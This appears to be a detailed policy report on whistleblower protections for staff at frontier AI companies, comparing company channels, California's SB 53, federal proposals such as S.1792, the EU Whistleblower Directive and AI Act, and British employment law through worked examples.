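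No company has met the second request. Anthropic has committed to monitoring its channel and having it reviewed, and it once gave some information about the channel's use in a review with METR. Staff would learn much more from regular figures. If they knew, for example, that 40 people had reported safety concerns in a year and that the company had changed course in ten cases, they would have some reason to think reporting was worth the risk.

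### How outside reviewers score them

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Three concern whistleblowing:

- **Transparency:** how much of its reporting system the company makes public.
- **Quality:** how well the policy matches international good practice and the particular needs of AI safety.
- **Culture and track record:** whether staff can safely speak up, judging by leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside evidence.

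These indicators make up most of the grade for governance and accountability, along with one on whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

These grades reflect more than the companies' whistleblowing policies. AIWI considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier company's, yet OpenAI scored below Anthropic and only slightly above Google DeepMind. The expert reviewers could weight each indicator as they liked, so a company's legal structure may have affected its grade more than its policy did.

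Meta's result shows why the policy alone is a poor guide. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's scores for policy quality reasonable, but found that the company undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) also notes that the National Labor Relations Board found some of Meta's earlier gag clauses illegal.

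Evidence about culture is often less relevant to AI safety. For Google, the same assessment cites a Florida lawsuit by a man who alleges retaliation after he reported his supervisor's misconduct, including drunkenness at work. If true, the allegation would reflect badly on how Google treats complaints, but it would be weak evidence of how Google DeepMind would handle a report of a skipped safety test.

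The institute relies mainly on public documents and a survey, in which 16 of the 35 questions concern whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta returned the survey in 2026, but xAI did not. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality, so agreement between the two organisations about a policy is not independent corroboration.

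*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined a broader set of promises, scoring 12 companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risk against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. On governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. A company that adopted the best governance practices found in the group would have scored 75%, so the low scores do not simply reflect how new the industry is.

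The evaluation measures what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But an employee deciding whether to report a concern may have only those written promises to rely on.

### Internal audit as another recipient

Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies a score of zero on involving internal audit, a team that checks whether the rest of the company follows its own procedures. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) suggests that such a team could also act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

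The proposal would help the OpenAI engineer in two ways. Auditors usually report to the board, so a warning about a skipped test could reach the board without passing through the managers who skipped it. Auditors can also obtain the launch file themselves, so the engineer would need to know only where they should look and would not have to copy confidential documents as proof.

But internal auditors are still employees, and executives may influence their budgets and careers. A team trained in finance might also fail to recognise an inadequate bioweapons test. Internal audit would therefore work better as an additional recipient of concerns than as a replacement for outside authorities.

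### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

AI companies publish too little to show how often internal reports succeed, so the best available evidence comes from other industries. For the study introduced earlier, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American support organisation. They typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. They recorded an answer as unknown when the sources did not settle the question, so many of their results are ranges.

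Half of the first reports went to outsiders, as did at least 83% of the last reports. This shift shows where people go when an internal report fails. It can't show how often internal reports fail, because the lists leave out problems that employers quietly fixed. Beri and Baker note that a 2019 study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, which did not depend on famous cases, found the same movement towards outsiders.

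Harassment was the most common form of retaliation, affecting 27% to 37% of the sample. Employers unfairly dismissed 20% to 30%, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, though it helped the careers of 17% to 30%.

These figures probably overstate the risk for an ordinary employee, because retaliation makes a case more newsworthy. The sample is also so small that, even if it were representative, chance could move the overall retaliation rate of 57% to 67% by about 18 percentage points in either direction. None of the cases began after 2020, so the study cannot show whether AI researchers, who are scarce and can easily find other work, face less retaliation or just suffer less from it.

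The low anonymity rate, 13%, is even less reliable, because someone who stays anonymous is unlikely to appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker also suggest that stress may have affected people's judgement about whether to seek anonymity.

The researchers found that most of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, but they could rule out every other motive in only 7% of cases. Money played a part in 27%. A compliance team that dismissed reports from people with a grudge or a financial interest would therefore miss many real problems.

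At least 43% of the whistleblowers had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. A ban on retaliation addresses only the fear. To address the doubt, a company would have to show that earlier reports led to changes, which is another reason to publish outcomes.

Data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission suggest that internal reporting may carry more risk than going straight to a regulator. According to AIWI, about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, but 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. If internal reporters faced the same risk as others, they would make up about 75% of the retaliation cases. The comparison is rough, since successful whistleblowers may differ from those who suffer retaliation, but the result makes sense because managers cannot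 punish someone for a report they do not know about.

### Confidential advice before speaking

AIWI recommends that insiders consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, even within the company. Its assessment of OpenAI's policy quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, which advises people to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by the company's legal department. Company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass a complaint to the government.

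That advice makes most sense for someone reporting fraud, who can go to an agency with the power to investigate. It suits the OpenAI engineer less well, because skipping the test may not have broken any law and the people most able to delay the launch work at OpenAI. A lawyer could still help the engineer decide what to put in writing and which documents to leave alone.

Several organisations help people get this kind of advice. AIWI, founded in 2024, puts insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free and gives insiders grants towards their defence. Psst is a non-profit that supports whistleblowers across the technology industry. Its co-founder, the lawyer Jennifer Gibson, helped AIWI review OpenAI's 2024 policy. Beri and Baker want governments to provide a similar service, partly because insiders may struggle to tell whether they have good grounds to believe a company broke a rule.

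AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask questions of independent technical experts they help choose. The questions must not reveal confidential information. This rule protects insiders, because the federal immunity for sharing trade secrets does not cover disclosures to technical experts. Conversations with an adviser who is not a lawyer may also lack attorney-client privilege.

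None of these organisations can demand a company's files, order it to investigate or stop it from dismissing someone. The engineer could ask an expert whether it is ever safe to release a powerful model without a particular test, and the answer might show that the concern was misplaced or more urgent than the engineer thought. But the expert could not confirm that OpenAI had skipped the test.

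## What United States law protects

Many separate federal and state laws, rather than a single federal one, protect whistleblowers in private companies. Each covers certain workers who report certain things to certain people. A worker who misses even one of these conditions usually has no protection.

Suppose a safety researcher leaves a large private AI lab in California and then posts on X that the lab released a model without a bioweapons test it had promised to run. None of the main American whistleblower statutes protects that post, though several would protect disclosing the same information to an official.

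### A broken promise can now break the law

AI staff have often had to report practices that were dangerous but lawful. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, changed this for some of them when it took effect in January 2026. It requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A developer that skips a test its framework requires is now breaking state law, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

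SB 53 covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI was large. Others may have crossed the thresholds since. Labs seldom publish how much computing power they use, so researchers at other companies may not know whether the law covers their employer.

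The promise must also appear in the framework, so a manager's assurance at a launch meeting would not be enough. A lab can drop a promise by changing its framework, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. During that time, someone checking a launch against the framework on the lab's website could be reading an outdated version.

SB 53 also affects how a lab can reply to the post. A large developer that falsely claimed to have run the test could face a second penalty for making a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That is some reason to give a specific denial more weight than a vague one, though a $1 million penalty is small for such a company.

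### Who can report under SB 53, and to whom

SB 53's own whistleblower provisions protect a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries after a developer loses control of a model and harm after the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). LawAI notes that a court could read the definition broadly enough to cover anyone in information security, or narrowly enough to cover only part of the safety team. A researcher who ran bioweapons tests would probably qualify under either reading.

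Covered employees can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, such as the skipped test. They can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

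- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI criticises this threshold, which would exclude a danger to 49 people, hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, and a huge cyberattack that a person directed. Employees also have no reliable way to estimate how many people an untested model might kill. The researcher would find it easier to report the broken promise, because that takes only reasonable cause to believe that the framework required the test and that the lab did not run it.

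The report must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Journalists, outside evaluators and the public are not on the list.

Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The developer must give the person who reported monthly updates, and share reports and its responses every quarter with officers and directors, except those the report accuses. For covered employees, these requirements fill two gaps in OpenAI's published policy, on deadlines for safety concerns and on telling the board. However, an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel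 properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, recover legal fees and ask for an injunction, which could keep them in their job while the case continues. When deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter colleagues from using their rights. SB 53 does not itself provide for compensation, but it preserves the remedies in other state laws. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* expected the lack of a compensation provision to cause further litigation. California can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. That is 0.002% of the revenue at which the law classifies a developer as large, so a lawsuit is more likely than the fine to deter a large developer.

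From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must give the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals on the employee reports the office has reviewed. The employee reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. Even a bare count would be useful, although a low one could mean that staff saw few problems or that they did not trust the office. LawAI warns that the Attorney General has no clear power to intervene when a danger involves no breach of the law.

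### The amendments of September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected more people. A California Legislature analysis of the 2 September 2025 version describes protection for employees and contractors, and the non-profit newsroom San Francisco Public Press reported that board members and corporate officers had once qualified too. By 5 September, amendments had limited the new protections to covered employees. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the newsroom he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved.

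The narrowing dismayed some early supporters. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called it "concerning", and Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy complained that the bill now covered "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company". The exclusion of contractors probably matters most, because labs often hire them to evaluate models and attack the models to find flaws.

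Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that the labs worried about their trade secrets, and that protecting more people would lead to more unfair claims. LawAI also sees some benefit in the limit, since people who handle safety incidents can best judge the risks. But the trade-secret argument is weak because SB 53 protects only reports to officials and people inside the company, so a contractor who wrote to the Attorney General would not be publishing anything. Unfair claims are a more reasonable worry, though a claimant must already show reasonable cause.

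The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm, determines which employees the law covers and does not limit what they may report. The text therefore does not support a further criticism by San Francisco Public Press, which reported that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, employees could raise safety problems only after someone had suffered harm. The law also requires reasonable cause and not proof, contrary to Rosenberg's claim that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove that a disaster was coming.

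### California's general law, and New York's

California already had a whistleblower statute covering every industry, Labor Code section 1102.5. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law and report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the Attorney General must run a hotline for such reports. An employee who suffers retaliation can seek damages and an injunction.

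California Labor Code section 1102.5, which predates SB 53, may now protect AI staff more than SB 53's own whistleblower provisions do. Because SB 53 made the promises in a developer's safety framework legally binding, section 1102.5 protects any employee of a large developer who reports a broken promise, including a salesperson who happens to see evidence of it. But it does not cover contractors or protect warnings about dangers that involve no violation of law.

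Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and San Francisco Public Press reported that the state would rely on its existing whistleblower statute to protect AI staff. That statute, Labor Law section 740, covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They can report to a supervisor or, usually after trying to alert the employer, to a public body. Remedies include reinstatement and lost pay. The statute sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. A researcher at a lab's New York office could therefore have more protection than a colleague in San Francisco.

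### Federal securities law

The two best-known federal laws for private-sector whistleblowers concern investors. Congress passed one of them, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It protects employees of listed companies and their subsidiaries who report suspected fraud on shareholders, or breaches of SEC rules, to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who wins a retaliation claim can get their job back, along with lost pay and legal costs.

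In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protections to employees of a listed company's contractors. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases were dismissed, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress closed that gap in 2010.

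The Dodd-Frank Act also added a second protection for whistleblowers, which applies whether or not the company is publicly listed. An employee who wins gets double back pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers lost his job after telling senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. He had no claim under Dodd-Frank because he had not told the SEC.

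Sarbanes-Oxley therefore protects American staff at Meta and at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is listed, but generally not staff at private labs. Dodd-Frank can help staff at private labs, because private companies also sell shares and can mislead investors. The researcher in the example could probably use it only if the lab had made its promise to investors and not just to the public.

A 2013 statute cited by Gitau and colleagues may also protect researchers at labs that do government work, because it covers employees of federal contractors. The matters they can report include a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so a researcher might be able to use the statute without identifying a broken law. A court could still ask how the danger related to the federal contract. The researcher would also have to report to a recipient listed in the statute, such as a member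 of Congress or an inspector general.

### What changes when an AI lab goes public

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Sarbanes-Oxley covers its staff only once its registration takes effect and it owes regular reports to the SEC. A researcher who then warned a manager that Anthropic was misleading shareholders about its safety tests would have federal protection without going to the SEC first. This is an improvement for AI staff, since managers are often the only people who can delay a launch.

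A listed company must also tell investors about its important risks in its prospectus and regular reports, so staff would have more official statements to compare with what they saw at work.

But securities law protects investors, so it covers a danger to the public only if the company has misled its shareholders about it. If a lab told shareholders that it might skip tests to keep up with rivals, it could release an untested model and its staff would have nothing to report under Sarbanes-Oxley.

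The post on X would not be protected even if the company were publicly traded. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed for talking to a newspaper about its financial controls. The court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects only reports to the recipients it names, which do not include the press. A court would probably treat social media the same way.

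### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. The House version is H.R.3460. The act would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI workers.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. They could also report an "AI violation", meaning either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A reasonable belief would be enough for either.

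Protection would cover disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with the power to act. A person who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the dispute into arbitration first.

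The bill's deadline for filing a lawsuit is ambiguous and needs redrafting. It bars a suit filed more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker learned the key facts, with an outer limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read the deadline as the later of the first two dates. The text could equally mean the earlier one, though the ten-year limit would then serve no purpose.

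A broader objection is that the bill covers far more than frontier labs. It defines AI to include most machine learning, and employers to include almost any business that pays people to work. A bank that uses a learning algorithm to approve loans might well be covered. This breadth has a purpose, since AI can be used dangerously outside labs, but it gives many industries a reason to oppose the bill.

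### What AIWI wants to change

Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, support the bill but proposed many amendments in July 2026. The most important would delete the words about a failure to "appropriately respond". As the bill is drafted, a worker may have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A lab that held one meeting about a skipped bioweapons test could claim to have responded appropriately, and nobody would know whether that was enough until courts had decided several cases. The federal law for government employees uses the same test of danger without this extra condition, so the deletion seems right.

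They would also add violations of state AI laws to what the bill counts as an AI violation. Without this change, the researcher would have to prove a danger even when the lab had plainly broken California's SB 53.

Another amendment would protect outside evaluators. If a tester's organisation works with a lab unpaid, the tester is neither the lab's employee nor its contractor. Without the amendment, the bill would probably stop the tester's own employer from firing them for reporting, but it would not stop the lab from punishing them by withdrawing access to its models.

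Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity because courts disagree about whether back pay includes unvested shares. They cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court excluded the equity, doubling the rest would give the engineer about 86% to 112% of a normal year's pay, so "double" back pay might only replace what they had lost. The proposals also include fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation, compared with California's $10,000.

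Other amendments would create a presumption of retaliation when punishment follows within 90 days of a report, protect the visas of foreign staff, and ban contracts that discourage reporting. One would make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to five years in prison if the worker had disclosed a substantial danger. Although prosecutors would have to prove intent, managers might become reluctant to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a concern, even when the dismissal was justified.

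The last proposal would help the researcher most. It would protect a public disclosure if earlier reports had failed, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the worker reasonably believed that official channels would be futile. Under the current bill, a worker whom every official had ignored would have no protected way to alert the public. The proposal goes further than the guide for legislators by Ganz and Koch, two of the same authors, which did not recommend such protection in the United States. A company could object that people who are certain of a danger will readily conclude that official channels are futile, but a court could reject that belief if it was unreasonable.

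### Whether Congress will act, and what it might override

S.1792 was still in the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If the bill does not pass before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment adds contractors, but S.1792 already covers them.

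Another federal proposal could both add and remove protections. The draft *Great American AI Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, contains anti-retaliation terms modelled closely on S.1792. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

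SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The House draft would probably preempt SB 53's framework rules, while section 1102.5 should remain in force because it does not target AI. But section 1102.5 protects reports of legal violations, and without SB 53 the skipped test might no longer be one. The House draft would create its own duty to follow a published framework, but it would give developers up to a year to comply. If its ban on state laws took effect immediately, AI staff could have fewer violations to report during that year than they do now.

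By September, the most likely route to federal whistleblower protection was a different bill, which senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. Semafor described it as the only viable option before 2027. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so the public could not tell whether it protected whistleblowers. Klobuchar also co-sponsors S.1792, which is a mildly hopeful sign.

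In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI laws. The order does not repeal SB 53, which stays in force unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

### The same post with one fact changed

The table uses the earlier example of the researcher who posted about the skipped test, on the assumption that the lab is a large developer whose framework required the test.

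| Facts | Does whistleblower law protect the post? | A report with better protection |
|---|---|---|
| Former employee of a private lab in California | No | Telling the SEC that the lab misled investors |
| Still employed there | No | Telling a manager or a government agency that the lab broke SB 53 |
| Contractor | No | Little in California; in New York, telling a supervisor or a public body |
| Former employee of a listed lab | No | Telling a federal agency or Congress that the lab misled shareholders |
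| Told the California Attorney General before posting | No | The earlier report, if the researcher was still an employee when they made it |

SB 53 may still help the former employee indirectly. California restricts separation agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and SB 53 makes skipping the test unlawful. The former employee could therefore argue that such an agreement cannot prohibit the post. But a court might find that the restriction covers harassment and similar misconduct, not model testing.

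Current employees have much better options than former employees, because neither of California's statutes clearly covers a person who first reports after leaving. A researcher who intends to tell the Attorney General should consider doing so before resigning, even though ex-employees may feel freer to speak.

The contractor has the least protection in California. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one lab over a long period might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but few people would want to risk their income on that argument. S.1792 would give contractors the same rights as staff. It would also protect former employees who went to a regulator or Congress, provided they reasonably believed the lab had failed to respond to a serious danger, but it would not protect any of the five posts.

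An employee who reports to the Attorney General before posting publicly is protected for the report but not for the post. If the lab then dismissed the employee, it would probably cite the post and any confidential information in it as the reason, and the employee would have to show that the report contributed to the decision.

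## When European and British law protects a public post

European and British law, unlike American law, can protect a public post. But the person posting usually has to report the problem privately first or have a good reason for not doing so.

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum rules that member states had to write into their own law by December 2021. An engineer in Paris therefore relies on French law, which may give more protection than the Directive requires but not less.

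### Who and what the Directive covers

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants. It also covers former workers, even if they first speak after leaving, whereas California's statutes do not clearly protect them.

The information must concern a breach of EU law in a listed area, such as product safety, public health or data protection. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and a reasonable suspicion that one is very likely to happen is enough. The Directive does not cover a danger that breaches no rule, so it does not protect a former researcher who posts that AI may one day cause human extinction, even if the researcher has good reasons for saying so. Member states can extend their own laws to cover such dangers.

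Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months after that to tell the person who made it what they are doing about it. They must open the channel to current workers and may open it to former ones. Anyone may skip the channel and go straight to a public authority, which must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six if it can justify the delay.

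### When the Directive allows a public disclosure

Article 15 of the Directive sets the conditions for going public. Together with the general conditions for protection, they work as a series of questions:

1. **Did the speaker have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach the Directive covers?** If not, the Directive does not protect the post.
2. **Had the speaker already reported to an authority, and did the deadline pass without appropriate action?** If so, the speaker may go public. An unanswered report to the company alone is not enough.
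3. **If not, did the speaker have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach might be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest"?** The Directive's examples are an emergency and a risk of irreversible damage. In such a case the speaker may post at once.
4. **If not, did the speaker have reasonable grounds to believe that going to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing?** This might be true if the authority was colluding with the company, or if someone might destroy the evidence. Here too, the speaker may post at once.

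A speaker who answers no to the last three questions has no protection under Article 15. The article does not apply to people who go directly to the press under national rules that protect press freedom.

The second question is hard to answer because the Directive does not define "appropriate action". An authority that opens an investigation within three months has probably taken such action, even if the model stays on sale. A speaker whose only objection is that the authority reached the wrong conclusion cannot count on protection.

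A company cannot hold speakers who meet the conditions liable for defamation, breaking confidentiality or disclosing trade secrets, as long as they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. If they suffer harm connected with their work, courts presume that it was retaliation, and whoever caused it must prove otherwise. Retaliation includes blacklisting someone across an industry and damaging their reputation on social media, both of which can hurt people who have already left. People who post anonymously keep these rights if the company later identifies them.

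No contract can remove these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one would not have helped the company against a post that met the conditions. But member states must penalise people who knowingly publish false information.

### Breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Article took effect on 2 August 2026. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission had warned that people who made such reports would not automatically be protected against retaliation until that date.

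A week before that date, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI changed much of the Act and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems, but it did not amend Article 87. The revised timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* also keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with no exception for whistleblowers.

Staff at frontier labs now have more breaches to report. The AI Act classes the most powerful general-purpose models as having "systemic risk", and the website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of a developer that violates Article 55 by not properly protecting such a model against cyberattacks. But developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, so the same weakness in an older model may not yet be a breach. An employee who misjudged this could still be protected,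 because the Directive requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the information falls within its scope.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Under the Directive, a report to an EU body like this counts the same as a report to a national authority.

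The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from people with a professional connection to a developer the AI Office supervises. Whistleblowers can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous while answering questions through a secure inbox. eucrim reports that the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it has authority to handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. People without a professional connection can use a separate complaints tool but must identify themselves.

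The Digital Omnibus also gave the Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that run on their developer's own general-purpose model, as many chatbots do. For these systems, the Office can inspect premises, copy records and ask staff for explanations, so it could check a claim that a journalist or a reader of X could not.

According to AIWI, the Office can assess a concern and give feedback even if the practice breaks no law. But the Directive would not protect the person who raised it unless they reasonably believed there was a breach. The protection also applies only where EU law governs the working relationship, so an engineer in San Francisco may be able to send a report without gaining any European rights.

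The Commission's page gives no figures on how many people have used the tool or what their reports led to. Member states must send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to national authorities if those statistics are available centrally, but this duty does not extend to the AI Office.

### The British test

Parliament added Britain's whistleblower protections to the *Employment Rights Act 1996* in 1998. They cover current and former workers, including agency staff and some contractors.

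Workers must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. Unlike the Directive, the Act can therefore protect a warning about a practice that is dangerous but lawful. The Act also applies wherever the problem occurs, so an engineer in London could report a decision made in California.

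The Act then asks more of the worker as the audience widens:

- **Employer:** the worker needs nothing beyond the reasonable belief described above.
- **Regulator:** the worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within the regulator's remit. The regulator must be a "prescribed person", meaning one that the government has listed for this purpose.
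- **The public:** the worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not be speaking for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. They must also have already told the employer or a prescribed regulator, or reasonably expect the employer to punish them for doing so. If no regulator is prescribed for the matter, a reasonable belief that the employer would probably hide or destroy the evidence is enough instead.

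The last group of conditions doesn't apply if the failure is "exceptionally serious". The worker can then go public without having reported it or feared punishment. The rules on truth, personal gain and reasonableness still apply. A tribunal judging reasonableness must consider who received the information, so telling one specialist journalist may be easier to justify than telling everyone on X.

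Part V of the same Act gives workers the right not to suffer harm from their employer because of a protected disclosure. Any contract term that forbids such a disclosure is void. But unlike the Directive, the Act's rules on protected disclosures do not protect against defamation claims, so a London engineer whose confidentiality agreement is unenforceable could still be sued for libel.

Britain also lacks an obvious regulator for frontier AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has the technical knowledge but is not a regulator. It depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. A report to AISI would meet the condition of having told a regulator only if the government had prescribed AISI for such matters.

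On 13 October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they had left over safety concerns, and the committee put their evidence to the companies the same day. The committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published five weeks later, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including insufficient protection for whistleblowers and the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models. Creating such a power might help whistleblowers as much as amending employment law, because an authority could then check what they say.

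### The same post in Paris and London

Suppose a security engineer leaves an AI lab and posts on X that the lab keeps its newest model's weights on servers that dozens of outside contractors can access with one shared password. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. The model is recent and powerful enough for Article 55 to apply, and the engineer has good grounds for the claim.

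The table shows how the timing of the post affects its protection. For Paris, it applies only the Directive's minimum rules, because member states' rules on public disclosure differ and many treat it as a last resort.

| When the engineer posts | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | Protected if the engineer reasonably believed that the danger was imminent or manifest, or that an authority would be no help | Protected if the engineer reasonably expected punishment for reporting, or if the failure was exceptionally serious, and posting was reasonable |
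| One month after reporting to an authority, with no action | As above, because the authority still has time | The earlier report counts if the authority was a prescribed person, but posting so soon must be reasonable |
| Seven months after reporting, with no action | Protected, because the deadline has passed | As above, but the long silence makes the post easier to justify |

The Paris engineer has a good argument for posting at once because nobody can recall stolen weights, which fits the Directive's example of irreversible damage. In London, the engineer could argue that the failure was exceptionally serious, but a tribunal might ask why they had to post publicly when that would also alert potential thieves. If the engineer had told only the lab before posting, that report would help in London but would not meet the Directive's condition that they first report to an authority.

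If the engineer published the server's address or the password, the Directive might not protect the disclosure of those details, because readers did not need them to understand the breach.

### Should speakers have to report first?

The engineer's post shows why lawmakers prefer private reports. Even without the password, criminals can learn from it which company to attack. An authority that received a private report could have the servers secured before outsiders knew about them. If the engineer was mistaken, perhaps because the lab had changed the password the week before, the authority could find that out without damaging the lab's reputation or exposing its staff to harassment.

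But three to six months is a long time to wait when someone could steal the weights in an afternoon. Both systems make exceptions for grave dangers, but the whistleblower has to predict whether a judge will later agree that the danger was grave enough, and many people with a career to lose would wait. The exceptions also suit slower dangers less well. An employee who thinks a lab's training methods will produce an uncontrollable model in three years would struggle to call that danger imminent, and may not be able to identify a breach either. In its guide for legislators, AIWI recommends covering serious risks of every kind, without SB 53's list of ways a catastrophe might happen. This would help an employee who can't identify a breach, but they would still have to justify going public.

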